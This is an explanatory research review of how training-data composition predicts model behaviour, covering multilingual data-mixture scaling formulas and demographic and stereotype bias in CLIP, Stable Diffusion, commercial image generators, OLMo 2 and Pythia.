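Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of Catalan and repeats them three times, so the model trains on 30 billion. The rest of the data, none of it repeated, is 100 billion tokens of Spanish, 50 billion of French and 400 billion in other languages. In this example, λ is 0.5 and the weights are invented. They are 0.2 for Spanish, 0.1 for French and, for simplicity, 0.01 for all the other languages. The Catalan then counts as 10 × [1 + (1 − e^(−1)) / 0.5], or 22.6 billion tokens. The Spanish adds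 20 billion, the French 5 billion and the rest 4 billion.

The developer now considers two changes. The first replaces all the Spanish with Chinese, which belongs to the "other" text. The second repeats the Catalan six times.

| Mixture | Catalan share of training text | Effective data from Catalan | Effective data from other languages | Total effective data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2% | 22.6 billion | 29 billion | 51.6 billion |
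| Chinese instead of Spanish | 5.2% | 22.6 billion | 10 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Catalan repeated six times | 9.8% | 28.4 billion | 29 billion | 57.4 billion |

Replacing the Spanish leaves the Catalan share unchanged but removes 37% of the effective data. Repeating the Catalan more often nearly doubles its share but adds only 11% to the effective data. If β is 0.41, the first change raises the data term of the loss by about 21% and the second lowers it by about 4%. Someone looking only at the Catalan share would expect no effect from the first change and a large one from the second.

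### Predicting the results of new mixtures

A formula with this many adjustable numbers could fit old results well and still fail on new ones, so Longpre and colleagues tested it on training runs they had left out when estimating those numbers. In the hardest test relevant to this question, they fitted the formula to models trained on one language, on two, or on a standard blend of about 420, and then predicted the loss of models trained on other mixtures of 4 to 50 languages. The table gives the R² for three versions of the formula, averaged over eight languages.

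| Text that the formula counts | Random selection of runs | Largest models | New language mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target language only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| Target language and all other text as one block | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Target language, three weighted languages and the rest | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

A negative R² means the formula did worse than predicting the average every time. Adding the total amount of text in other languages fixes this problem for large models but barely helps with new mixtures, for which the formula has to include which other languages are present. The typical error is 60% of the original spread when predicting from target-language text alone, and 42% with the full formula.

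Even the simplest version of the formula uses the size of the model, the absolute amount of text in the target language and the number of times the model is trained on that text. An auditor who counts only shares would lack all three, so 0.64 is probably a generous estimate of how well shares alone could predict results for new mixtures. The 0.64 also concerns how one language fares in different models, whereas the correlation of 0.86 in finished models compares languages with vastly different amounts of text.

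Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Exploring Polyglot Harmony*, a paper mainly from ByteDance, after running more than 300 experiments with models trained on 2 to 16 languages. For models trained on up to 100 billion tokens, a formula that assumed the loss in each language depended only on that language's own text fit the results with an R² between 0.65 and 0.77. Allowing for interactions between languages raised the R² to 0.98 or 0.99. The second formula also predicted the loss of models trained on a trillion tokens, with an R² of 0.94 to 0.96. In one example, Arabic always made up 10% of the data, but the results in Arabic changed substantially depending on which of four other languages made up most of the rest.

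Guo and colleagues also found that the choice of other languages in the training data matters most when a language's own share is small. A language's share is therefore least useful to auditors for the languages people worry about most. As the total amount of data grows, languages depend less on each other.

The formulas may also be least reliable for small languages. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a third such formula and tested it on 50 random mixtures of languages. They excluded mixtures that gave any language less than about 1.5 billion tokens, because training became unstable. The dataset that Longpre and colleagues used contains only 770 million distinct tokens of Swahili, a language with tens of millions of speakers.

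A formula that predicts well can still lead to a poor choice of mixture. Cao and colleagues used several formulas to choose a mixture of ten languages, then trained a small model on each mixture. The mixture based on Longpre and colleagues' formula gave a total loss of 25.35, worse than the 24.44 from giving every language 10%. Their own formula did best, at 24.11, but Cao and colleagues had an interest in that result and may not have used the rival formula as well as its inventors would have. Still, the comparison shows the risk of relying on a formula to fix a model's weaknesses without training the model to check.

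### Script, family and the number of languages

If other languages matter, an auditor needs to know which ones help. Longpre and colleagues measured this by training a model on one target language and another model on an equal mixture of the target and a partner language. If the first model reaches a certain loss after d tokens and the second needs T tokens to reach the same loss, the transfer score is

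−(T − 2d) / d.

A score of zero means the mixed model needed twice as many tokens in total, and therefore as much text in the target language. A positive score means the partner language reduced the amount of target-language text needed, and a negative score means it increased that amount.

The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. On this scale, the mixed model typically needed about 12% more target-language text when the scripts matched and about 20% more when they differed. Sharing a language family also helped, but less. The researchers think script matters because languages with the same script can share tokens. They directly measured fewer than 100 of the 1,444 scores and estimated the rest from experiments that took less compute.

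Language family and script only roughly predict how much one language helps another. English was, as one might expect, among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but Hebrew was also among them for 11. How much one language helped another was also a poor predictor of how much it was helped in return, with a correlation of −0.11 across all pairs. But related languages with the same script, such as French and Spanish, usually helped each other about equally.

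An experiment by Cao and colleagues shows that language family alone can't always explain how the mix of training languages affects a model's loss. Chinese, Japanese and Spanish belong to three different families, but written Japanese uses many Chinese characters. The team kept Chinese at 5% of the training data and varied the proportions of Japanese and Spanish. A formula that counted only text from Chinese's own family couldn't explain any of the changes in the Chinese loss, because the Chinese share never changed. A formula with separate weights for Japanese and Spanish explained them with an R² of 0.93.

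The number of tokens, or pieces, into which a tokenizer splits text may matter even for languages in the same script. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tests embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. Search engines use them to match questions with documents. In the test, a model is given a sentence, its correct English translation, and an English sentence with a changed meaning. For example, the correct translation might be "The doctor believes the treatment works" and the changed one "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". The model passes if it rates the correct translation as closer to the original sentence. Across three collections of texts covering up to 275 languages, models did worse on languages that a widely used tokenizer splits into more pieces. The rank correlations, which compare the order of languages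 on the two measures, were −0.52, −0.71 and −0.79. An outsider can count these pieces without seeing any training data, although the count partly reflects the languages of the text used to build the tokenizer.

Training a separate model for each language is impractical for most languages, even though the negative average scores for pairs of languages might seem to support it. The scores come from models that had 42 billion tokens of text in the target language, and many languages have far less. Languages also interfered less with each other in larger models.

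Longpre and colleagues estimated the cost of covering more languages with a second formula:

loss = E + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β.

Here, K is the number of languages and D is the amount of text in each, which is the same for every language. The researchers estimated φ at 0.11, so each additional language uses some of the model's capacity. They estimated ψ at −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when more languages are present.

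Suppose a developer wants a model to cover four times as many languages without getting worse in the original ones. According to the formula, the way that takes the least compute is to make the model 1.4 times as large and train it on 2.74 times as much text in total. Each original language then has a quarter of its former share and 32% less text, but its expected loss is unchanged. An auditor who compared the shares in the two models would wrongly expect the newer one to be much worse in every original language.

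### The languages of the fine-tuning data

Much less is known about how the languages used in later training stages affect the finished model. The closest thing to a controlled experiment also comes from Longpre and colleagues, who took a model already trained on about 420 languages and continued training it on just one. They call this fine-tuning, though it uses ordinary text rather than examples of good answers. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size from scratch on the same language.

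The fine-tuned model was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Both models were trained on the same text in this experiment, so the initial advantage must come from the fine-tuned model's earlier multilingual training. Many languages have too little text for a model trained from scratch to catch up. If Swahili followed the same pattern as the eight languages in this comparison, a developer would have to repeat all 770 million tokens of Swahili text about 190 times, and the later repetitions would add almost no improvement. A small amount of text in a language can therefore be very useful if the model has already been trained on other languages, as the fine-tuned versions of Whisper also showed.

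Evidence on the examples used in fine-tuning is weaker. Michail and colleagues examined an embedding model from Alibaba whose developers published the amount of data in each language for both stages of training. The model first learned to fill in missing words, then learned from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. The table again shows rank correlations, here between the amount of data in each stage and the model's accuracy.

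| Test collection | Languages | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24++ | 61 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| FLORES-200 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| BOUQuET | 275 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Fine-tuning data was a better predictor than pretraining data in all three collections, which suggests that auditing pretraining data alone would miss something important. But languages with plenty of pretraining text usually have plenty of fine-tuning text too, and nobody varied one while holding the other constant. The fine-tuning task also closely resembles the test, since both involve recognizing which texts belong together. Pretraining might matter more for tasks that depend on knowledge or fluent writing. Even the highest correlation, 0.68, accounts for less than half of the variation in the ranking of languages.

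Studies of embedding models and of continued training on ordinary text can't show what the languages in a chatbot's post-training contribute, because chatbots go through other kinds of post-training. To find out, researchers would need to post-train copies of one base model on different mixtures of languages and compare the results.

### From test loss to correct answers

The formulas for language mixtures predict test loss, but users care about whether the answers are right. To check how closely loss is related to accuracy, Cao and colleagues trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on different mixtures and compared the loss in each language with accuracy on three tests of everyday reasoning. Loss predicted accuracy with an R² between 0.86 and 0.996 in nine of the ten combinations of test and language. In the tenth, a Japanese test of working out whom a pronoun refers to, the R² was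 0.675.

Within one language, a lower loss usually means better answers. But the researchers had to fit a separate line for each combination of test and language, so the same loss in Japanese and English need not mean the same accuracy. An auditor therefore couldn't compare the quality of service in two languages from their losses alone. The models were also small and had no post-training, and the tests were multiple-choice.

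The mix of languages can also affect answers less than other differences between models do. Guo and colleagues tried five ways of dividing a trillion tokens among 16 languages, and the resulting models scored between 32% and 35% on a set of exam questions in Chinese. Qwen-3, an openly available model of broadly similar size, scored 45%. A different developer trained that model on far more text.

The best mixture of languages can depend on whether the goal is low loss or high accuracy, and on which languages are included. To minimize total loss over ten languages, Cao and colleagues chose a mixture with 26% English. To maximize average accuracy in choosing sensible endings for short passages in five languages, they chose 95.7% English, 4% Croatian, and 0.1% each of German, French and Spanish. This mixture scored 35.6% on average, compared with 34.3% when each language had an equal share. The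 difference is small, and random guessing would score 25%. The average can rise because English improves while French gets worse, so anyone concerned about French speakers would need to see the French score separately.

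## Image models: who is pictured with which words

The results for speech and written languages mostly concern how well models work for each group. Image models allow a more direct test of how models treat groups, because researchers can count who appears in the pictures paired with a word and then check whom a trained model associates with that word.

Most of this research uses CLIP or Stable Diffusion. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers. It is trained on captioned pictures to make each picture's numbers similar to those of its own caption and different from those of other captions, so it can score how well any text fits any picture. Stable Diffusion generates pictures from written prompts by starting with random noise and gradually turning it into an image that fits the prompt. Its early versions use the part of CLIP that processes text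 to turn the prompt into numbers.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from Common Crawl. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels the people in the roughly 376 million images that were still available to download.

An object-detection program first drew boxes around 277 million apparent people. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender is hard to judge in such small pictures. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. A person who checked 200 images found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In 10% the program had boxed something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% it had missed somebody.

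To label gender, the team had three models that can read images sort 3 million of the boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. They then trained a smaller classifier on 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all with unanimous labels, and used it to label the whole dataset. They did the same for seven ethnic categories, starting from images whose captions contained related words, such as country names.

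Two human judges then labelled 648 images. The team measured agreement with Cohen's κ (kappa), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On ethnicity, κ was 0.638 between the classifier and the judges, and 0.654 between the two judges. The classifier agreed with the judges nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but neither figure is high. Perceived ethnicity is partly subjective, and the people in the pictures might describe themselves differently. On gender, the classifier and the judges never confused men with women, although the classifier sometimes guessed from clothing when the judges chose "unclear".

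About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show White people, four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no ethnic label because the picture gives too little information, so White people appear in more than half of the boxes that have one.

A second audit shows how much such shares depend on the labelling tool. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) sampled about a million web addresses from LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M, and analysed the 79,902 usable faces found. One widely used program, FairFace, classified 57% to 61% of the faces as male, while another, DeepFace, classified more than 70% as male. The sampling error was only about half a percentage point, so the choice of program mattered far more than the size of the sample. The programs also gave conflicting results on whether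 Black women were over- or under-represented.

### Crime words

Girrbach and colleagues also found the images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, and compared the people in those images with the people in the whole dataset. A change of +100% means that a group's share of the people in the crime-word images is twice its share in the whole dataset.

| Group | Change in share among images with crime words |
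|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

If a group made up 4% of the labelled people and its change were as large as that for Middle Eastern people, it would therefore make up about 12% of those pictured with crime words. The count doesn't distinguish suspects from victims, police officers or actors in crime films. But captions of Middle Eastern people were also the most negative overall. Of their captions that weren't neutral, an automatic scoring tool rated 40% negative, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women of all groups.

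### From the data to the models

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether such counts predict what models do in the case of gender, using two lists of words that describe people. The longer list has 2,261 usable entries, which are social roles and occupations such as "sailor" and "homeowner". The other has 356 entries and includes more general words, many of them adjectives. The team dropped words that appeared fewer than 100 times in the data.

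A word's female ratio is based on every caption that contains the word and whose image shows only women or only men. The ratio is the share of these captions whose image shows women. For example, if 6,000 such captions contain "sailor" and 900 of their images show women, the word's female ratio is 15%.

CLIP doesn't draw people, so the team measured how closely it associates each word with pictures of women and of men. For a word c, the score is

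d(c) = (average similarity of c to pictures of women − average similarity of c to pictures of men) / standard deviation of all these similarities.

If "nurse" had an average similarity of 0.24 to pictures of women and 0.21 to pictures of men, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the score would be 1.5. A negative score means the word is closer to pictures of men.

For Stable Diffusion, the team used the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the word. For each word, they aimed for 100 images showing exactly one person of recognizable gender, and stopped after 500 attempts if they had fewer. The score was the percentage of those images that showed women. They then fitted a straight line to predict each model's score for a word from the word's female ratio in LAION-400M.

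| Model | Pictures used to test it | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | From LAION-400M | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| CLIP | From two other collections | 0.75 and 0.80 | 0.57 and 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 | None needed | 0.80 | 0.64 and 0.63 |

These results are for the list of roles and occupations. The fit was weaker for the other list, perhaps because its more general words often appear in captions that aren't about people. Similar patterns held across 12 CLIP models. CLIP's associations matched the data best when the team tested it on pictures from its training dataset.

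If the percentage of women typically varied by 25 points between words, predictions with an R² of 0.64 would typically be off by 15 points. Fitting curves instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three percentage points, so the straight line isn't the main source of the remaining error.

Girrbach and colleagues summarize the result by saying that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in these models. That figure is the R², which measures how well the data predict the differences between words, so a model can be heavily skewed overall without lowering it. If Stable Diffusion's share of women had been 10 percentage points lower for every word, R² would have been the same. The result also does not show that the training data caused 60–70% of the bias, because the team did not change the data and retrain the models.

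The Stable Diffusion result is also less direct than the CLIP result. Versions 1.1 and 1.4, from 2022, were trained on parts of LAION-5B rather than on LAION-400M, and the team assumed that words and people are paired in similar ways in both datasets. One of the models that helped create the gender labels for LAION-400M also labelled the generated images, so the same mistakes could have appeared in both sets of labels and raised the correlation. This is probably a small problem, because people and programs agree well on perceived gender.

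The test was inconclusive for ethnicity because too few images of non-white people appeared with the listed words. The +206% figure therefore describes the data, and the study doesn't establish that either model learned the association.

### When captions and prompts differ

A model can follow the data closely in its ranking of words and still exaggerate the imbalance for each one. Researchers call this bias amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for it in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, using 62 occupations, four prompts, and 500 generated images for each combination. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images, then

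amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

Women made up 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. The amplification is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50|, or 15 percentage points.

But many training captions mention gender, while the prompts did not. Captions are especially likely to mention a person's gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of images of female mechanics had captions that mentioned gender, compared with 30% of images of male mechanics. Among images of engineers with captions that did not mention gender, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images.

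The training captions and the prompts can also use the same word differently. In the captions, "president" often means the head of a company or a sports association, whereas Stable Diffusion usually draws a head of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions closer to the prompts, then used the training captions themselves as prompts. The table gives the results for version 1.4.

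| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the model look better than it should, because many of those prompts told it which gender to draw. Among captions without gender words, the average was 2.05 points. The team also left out occupations for which the data and the model leaned toward opposite genders, which removes some of the worst predictions. Still, most of the apparent amplification disappeared without any change to the model.

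An auditor could therefore predict Stable Diffusion's output quite well from the right captions, but would need to know which prompts users will type. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women, so a single count for the word "attorney" can't predict both results. Because Girrbach and colleagues counted every caption containing a word, differences between captions and prompts may account for some of the variation their line did not explain.

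### Balancing the data

If these associations came only from how often men and women appear with each word, balancing those counts should remove them. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *CLIP the Bias* (2024) by training more than 150 CLIP models. They removed about 10% of the training examples so that men and women appeared equally often and gender no longer correlated with occupation.

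They distinguished two kinds of bias. The first is a general preference for one gender, which they measured by testing whether the model matched "man" or "woman" more closely to pictures that mostly showed no people. Balancing the data reduced this preference, and the data used last in training had by far the greatest influence. A model trained on balanced data only for the last 10% of its training ended up much less biased, and one switched back to the original data for the last 10% lost most of the benefit. The average composition of all the training data is clearly the wrong measure for this kind of bias.

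The second kind, an association between gender and occupation, changed gradually with the amount of balanced data, whether the model saw that data first or last. In one test, the researchers showed a newer CLIP-style model a random picture of a man and one of a woman, and asked which showed a person with a given occupation. The gap is the difference between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman. A gap of 38.8 points means it chose one gender about 69% of the time. The table gives the largest gap for any occupation.

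| Test collection | Original data | Balanced data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

Balancing helped, but at least 70% of the largest gap remained in every collection. Given the strong correlation in LAION-400M, a developer might have expected a much larger reduction. The two results are compatible because a model can learn an association indirectly. In an example from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, men and women appear equally often as pilots, but a cockpit looks like a machine, and machines may appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data, so the model may still associate pilots with men.

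They tried to break such indirect links by also separating gender from intermediate concepts such as "computer" and "briefcase". This further reduced the general preference for one gender but made balancing less effective for occupations, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once. The balanced model in the table used this version, so simpler balancing might have done better. The gender and occupation labels were also assigned automatically, and any errors in them would have left some imbalance in place.

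### Larger and more selective datasets

Training on more data doesn't reliably help either. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP models of the same design trained on LAION-400M or on LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B (about 2 billion images). They had each model assign one of eight labels to photographs of 597 people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. The labels were "human being", "animal", three species of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

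The table shows the percentage of men the models labelled "criminal". The two smaller models have about 150 million parameters each and differ in the size of the squares they divide a picture into. The large model has 428 million parameters.

| Men | Small, 32-pixel squares: 400M | Same: 2B | Small, 16-pixel squares: 400M | Same: 2B | Large: 400M | Same: 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99% | 80% | 89% | 49% | 12% | 77% |
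| Latino | 98% | 51% | 84% | 38% | 2% | 71% |
| White | 89% | 33% | 63% | 27% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian | 89% | 10% | 42% | 10% | 0% | 29% |

With the larger dataset, the smaller models used the label less and the large model used it far more. The gap between groups could grow even when the overall rate fell. In the first small model, the gap between Black and White men grew from 10 to 46 percentage points.

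The order of the groups was more stable. Black men received the label most often in all six cases, and in five of them Latino men came second, White men third and Asian men last. This is close to the order of the crime-word counts in LAION-400M, so the counts may give a rough idea of which groups a model will most often label criminal. They don't predict how often it will do so, since three models trained on LAION-400M applied the label to 12%, 89% and 99% of Black men.

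Birhane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact numbers because a different set of labels, or a synonym for "human being", could reverse the results. They also could not control training details such as the number of passes through the data. The datasets differ in more than size, since the makers of LAION-2B-en accepted pictures that matched their captions less closely. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found that hateful content in the captions got worse with dataset size. An auditor who had noticed this might have predicted the change in the large model, but would have been wrong about the two smaller ones.

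In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) examined 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They measured how strongly the models associated groups, such as European Americans and African Americans, with pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. The choice of dataset predicted these associations better than the model's size or design. However, the predictor was which dataset the developer used, not how many people of each group it contained. Someone with a new dataset would still have to train a model on it to find out how biased the model is.

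Some datasets contain only pictures and captions that a neural network has selected as likely to improve a model's accuracy. Ghate and colleagues found that models trained on such data tended to have stronger biases. But in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) found that one such dataset, DFN-5B, gave the best results on a test in which models judge whether celebrities are blond. Each model's score is its accuracy on the combination of gender and hair colour it handles worst, typically blond men. Models trained on DFN-5B averaged 86.2%. This kind of filtering can therefore make a model more accurate for a rare group while strengthening its associations between groups and unpleasant things.

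Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 models. Scores on the hair-colour test had a rank correlation of 0.57 with training dataset size and 0.48 with model size. When only model size differed, larger models did slightly worse on average.

### Newer image generators

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, from version 1.5 to version 3 Medium. With each model, they generated 100 images for each of 20 occupations, split among five prompts that did not mention gender. Women hold about half of the jobs in these occupations on average, according to US labour statistics. The last column shows how much the share of men typically varies with the wording of the prompt, in percentage points.

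| Model | Men in the images | Women's share compared with labour statistics | Variation between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points lower | 9.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points lower | 12.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points lower | 12.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points lower | 13.3 |

The newest of the four models came closest to the labour statistics, but not in every occupation. Men appeared in 98% of its pictures of pilots, up from 80–88% in the earlier models. Gupta and Brown labelled gender with DeepFace, the program that found more men than FairFace did in LAION-5B, so all the male shares may be somewhat too high. One of the two researchers checked 50 images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. They did not examine the training data, so they could not tell whether new data or other changes to the models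 caused the differences.

Commercial generators can differ even more. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested the January 2026 versions of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each model generated 400 images for each of four prompts that didn't specify gender, ethnicity or occupation. The Google model drew women 93.7% of the time, and the OpenAI model drew men 70.6% of the time. DeepFace classified about 96% of the people from each model as white, and it classified no one in the Google model's 1,600 images as Black.

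Both LAION audits found more men than women, so someone using those datasets as a stand-in for Google's training data would have wrongly predicted that Google's model would draw mostly men. Google may have used very different data, or later training may have changed the model's outputs. Balestri could observe only the outputs, so he couldn't separate these explanations. Wording also had a large effect on the OpenAI model, which drew men for 99.2% of requests for "a human being" but only 27.5% of requests for "someone".

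Developers can also change the output by adding instructions to a user's request, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, tested how image generators respond to prompts meant to diversify the people pictured. The prompts changed the mix of people a lot in Google's Imagen 4.0 and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, but little in DALL-E 3. Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, producing pictures that were uniform in a different way.

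Whether such changes count as improvements depends partly on how bias is judged, and all the comparisons so far rely on automatic measures. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) asked users to rate the bias in pictures from five generators, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.1, and found that established automatic measures agreed only partly with the users' ratings.

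## Stereotypes in language models: from the corpus to the finished assistant

Researchers can compare a language model with its training text, as they can compare an image model with its captioned pictures. Yahia and colleagues did this on an unusually large scale, measuring stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Most are from OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3, and the older Pythia family. The developers of both families published their training data.

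Earlier experiments with Pythia focused on gender. In 2023, its developers swapped pronouns in part of the pretraining data to study how the frequency of gendered terms affects gender bias, and a later project compared models that differed only in their random seeds. Yahia and colleagues covered eleven kinds of bias, including those based on race, religion, age and disability, and also followed OLMo 2 through mid-training and post-training.

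### Pairs of sentences and nearby words

Their two main tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, consist of pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. One pair in the style of CrowS-Pairs is "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each sentence, adjusted for length. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence is more probable, and a score of 50% is supposed to mean no preference. They used an English version of CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 pairs and a part of StereoSet with 2,106.

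To compare these preferences with the training data, they used pointwise mutual information, which compares co-occurrence with chance. In terms of word counts, it is

log₂ [ n(x near y) · M / ( n(x) · n(y) ) ],

where M is the number of words in the corpus and "near" means within 40 words. They also added 1 to each count, so that words that never meet don't produce the logarithm of zero.

Take the pair "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". Suppose a sample of a billion words contains "Italy" 50,000 times, "lazy" 10,000 times and "diligent" 4,000 times. Suppose also that 100 of the mentions of Italy have "lazy" nearby and 20 have "diligent". "Lazy" appears near Italy five times as often, but it is also the commoner word. The expression in brackets comes to 200 for "lazy" and 100 for "diligent", so the association with "lazy" is only twice as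 strong. The logarithms are 7.6 and 6.6, and the difference between them is 1. (Both are well above zero because each mention of Italy has 80 neighbouring words, but this cancels out in the difference.)

A positive difference means that the corpus leans towards the stereotype. Yahia and colleagues calculated this difference for every pair and checked whether the model favoured the stereotype more in pairs with larger differences. They used a partial rank correlation to remove the influence of sentence length and word frequency. Without that step, a model might appear to favour a stereotype simply because "lazy" is more common than "diligent".

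The measure is crude because a page saying Italians are not lazy adds as much to the count as a page saying they are.

### When the associations appear

An untrained model's preferences were unrelated to the corpus. By step 2,000 of pretraining, the correlation between the two was reliably positive on both tests in OLMo 2 1B and a Pythia model, each with a billion parameters. In OLMo 2 it rose sharply early in pretraining and then changed little, even in post-training. It was also positive for most individual kinds of bias. The corpus therefore contains information about which stereotypes a model will favour, but a correlation can be reliably above zero and still be too weak to predict what a model will do with a particular pair of sentences.

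The stereotypes themselves also appear early in pretraining. OLMo 2 1B's CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% before training to 59.7% at the end of pretraining. Nearly two-thirds of that rise happened in the first 10,000 of 1.9 million steps, or 0.5% of pretraining. By step 130,000, about 7% of the way through, the score had reached 58.1%.

Over the same period, the model was learning to write fluent English. Across its pretraining checkpoints, its CrowS-Pairs score had a correlation of 0.90 with its performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model learns both stereotypes and language by learning which words go together. If so, it would be hard to stop training after the model writes well but before it picks up stereotypes. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* reports a more favorable trade-off for one larger Pythia model, which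 became more confident in predicting "male" for people in various occupations as training went on. Using an earlier checkpoint improved fairness by 92.5% on the paper's own measure and lowered LAMBADA accuracy by 1.7%.

Text late in pretraining may still have an influence, despite the long plateau. Developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so the last tenth resembles the first, and more of the same text would probably change little. In the CLIP experiments, switching to different data for the last tenth of training strongly affected the model's general preference for one gender.

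The table shows OLMo 2 1B's CrowS-Pairs scores for most kinds of bias, at three points in its training.

| Kind of bias | Pairs | Untrained | End of pretraining | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or colour | 508 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 320 | 56.9% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| Nationality | 216 | 38.4% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| Social class or occupation | 190 | 47.4% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
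| Religion | 111 | 20.7% | 43.2% | 44.1% |
| Sexual orientation | 93 | 28.0% | 44.1% | 40.9% |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 43.1% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Disability | 65 | 52.3% | 75.4% | 70.8% |
| All pairs | 1,677 | 46.1% | 59.7% | 59.7% |

The first column of scores shows that 50% is not always a neutral baseline. A model with random weights has no training on religion, yet it favoured the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the religion pairs. That must come from the sentences themselves, perhaps from differences in length that the adjustment doesn't fully remove. The trained model's score of 43% is 22 points higher than the untrained model's, so although it is below 50%, it doesn't necessarily indicate mild resistance to religious stereotypes.

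The overall score was the same before and after mid-training and post-training. Scores for some kinds of stereotype moved by several points, but these scores are often based on few sentence pairs. The rise of 8.3 points for physical appearance, for example, amounts to six pairs.

### Changing the recipe

If the corpus determines which stereotypes a model learns, changing the corpus should change the scores. The 25 models that differ only in their training data each had a billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Five trained on Dolma 1.7 (web pages plus sources such as Reddit and computer code), DCLM-Baseline (filtered web pages), or a blend of the two.

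| DCLM-Baseline | Dolma 1.7 | StereoSet score | CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60.97% | 56.17% |
| 25% | 75% | 61.82% | 57.66% |
| 50% | 50% | 61.40% | 58.56% |
| 75% | 25% | 63.49% | 58.62% |
| 100% | 0% | 61.92% | 59.15% |

Linear interpolation between the two pure corpora gives a predicted StereoSet score of 61.7% for the mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline. This prediction is off by 1.8 points, a small error in absolute terms but nearly twice the difference between the pure corpora's scores. On CrowS-Pairs, the scores rose steadily with the share of DCLM-Baseline. Five scores would consistently rise or consistently fall by chance about once in 60 times. The irregular pattern on StereoSet may therefore reflect noise more than how corpora combine, particularly as each score has a margin of error of about two points.

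A second source of noise is the random seed. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained on the same data with different seeds. Their scores ranged from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet and from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs. On both tests, these ranges are wider than the gap between pure Dolma and pure DCLM-Baseline. For physical appearance, scores differed by up to 19 points between seeds.

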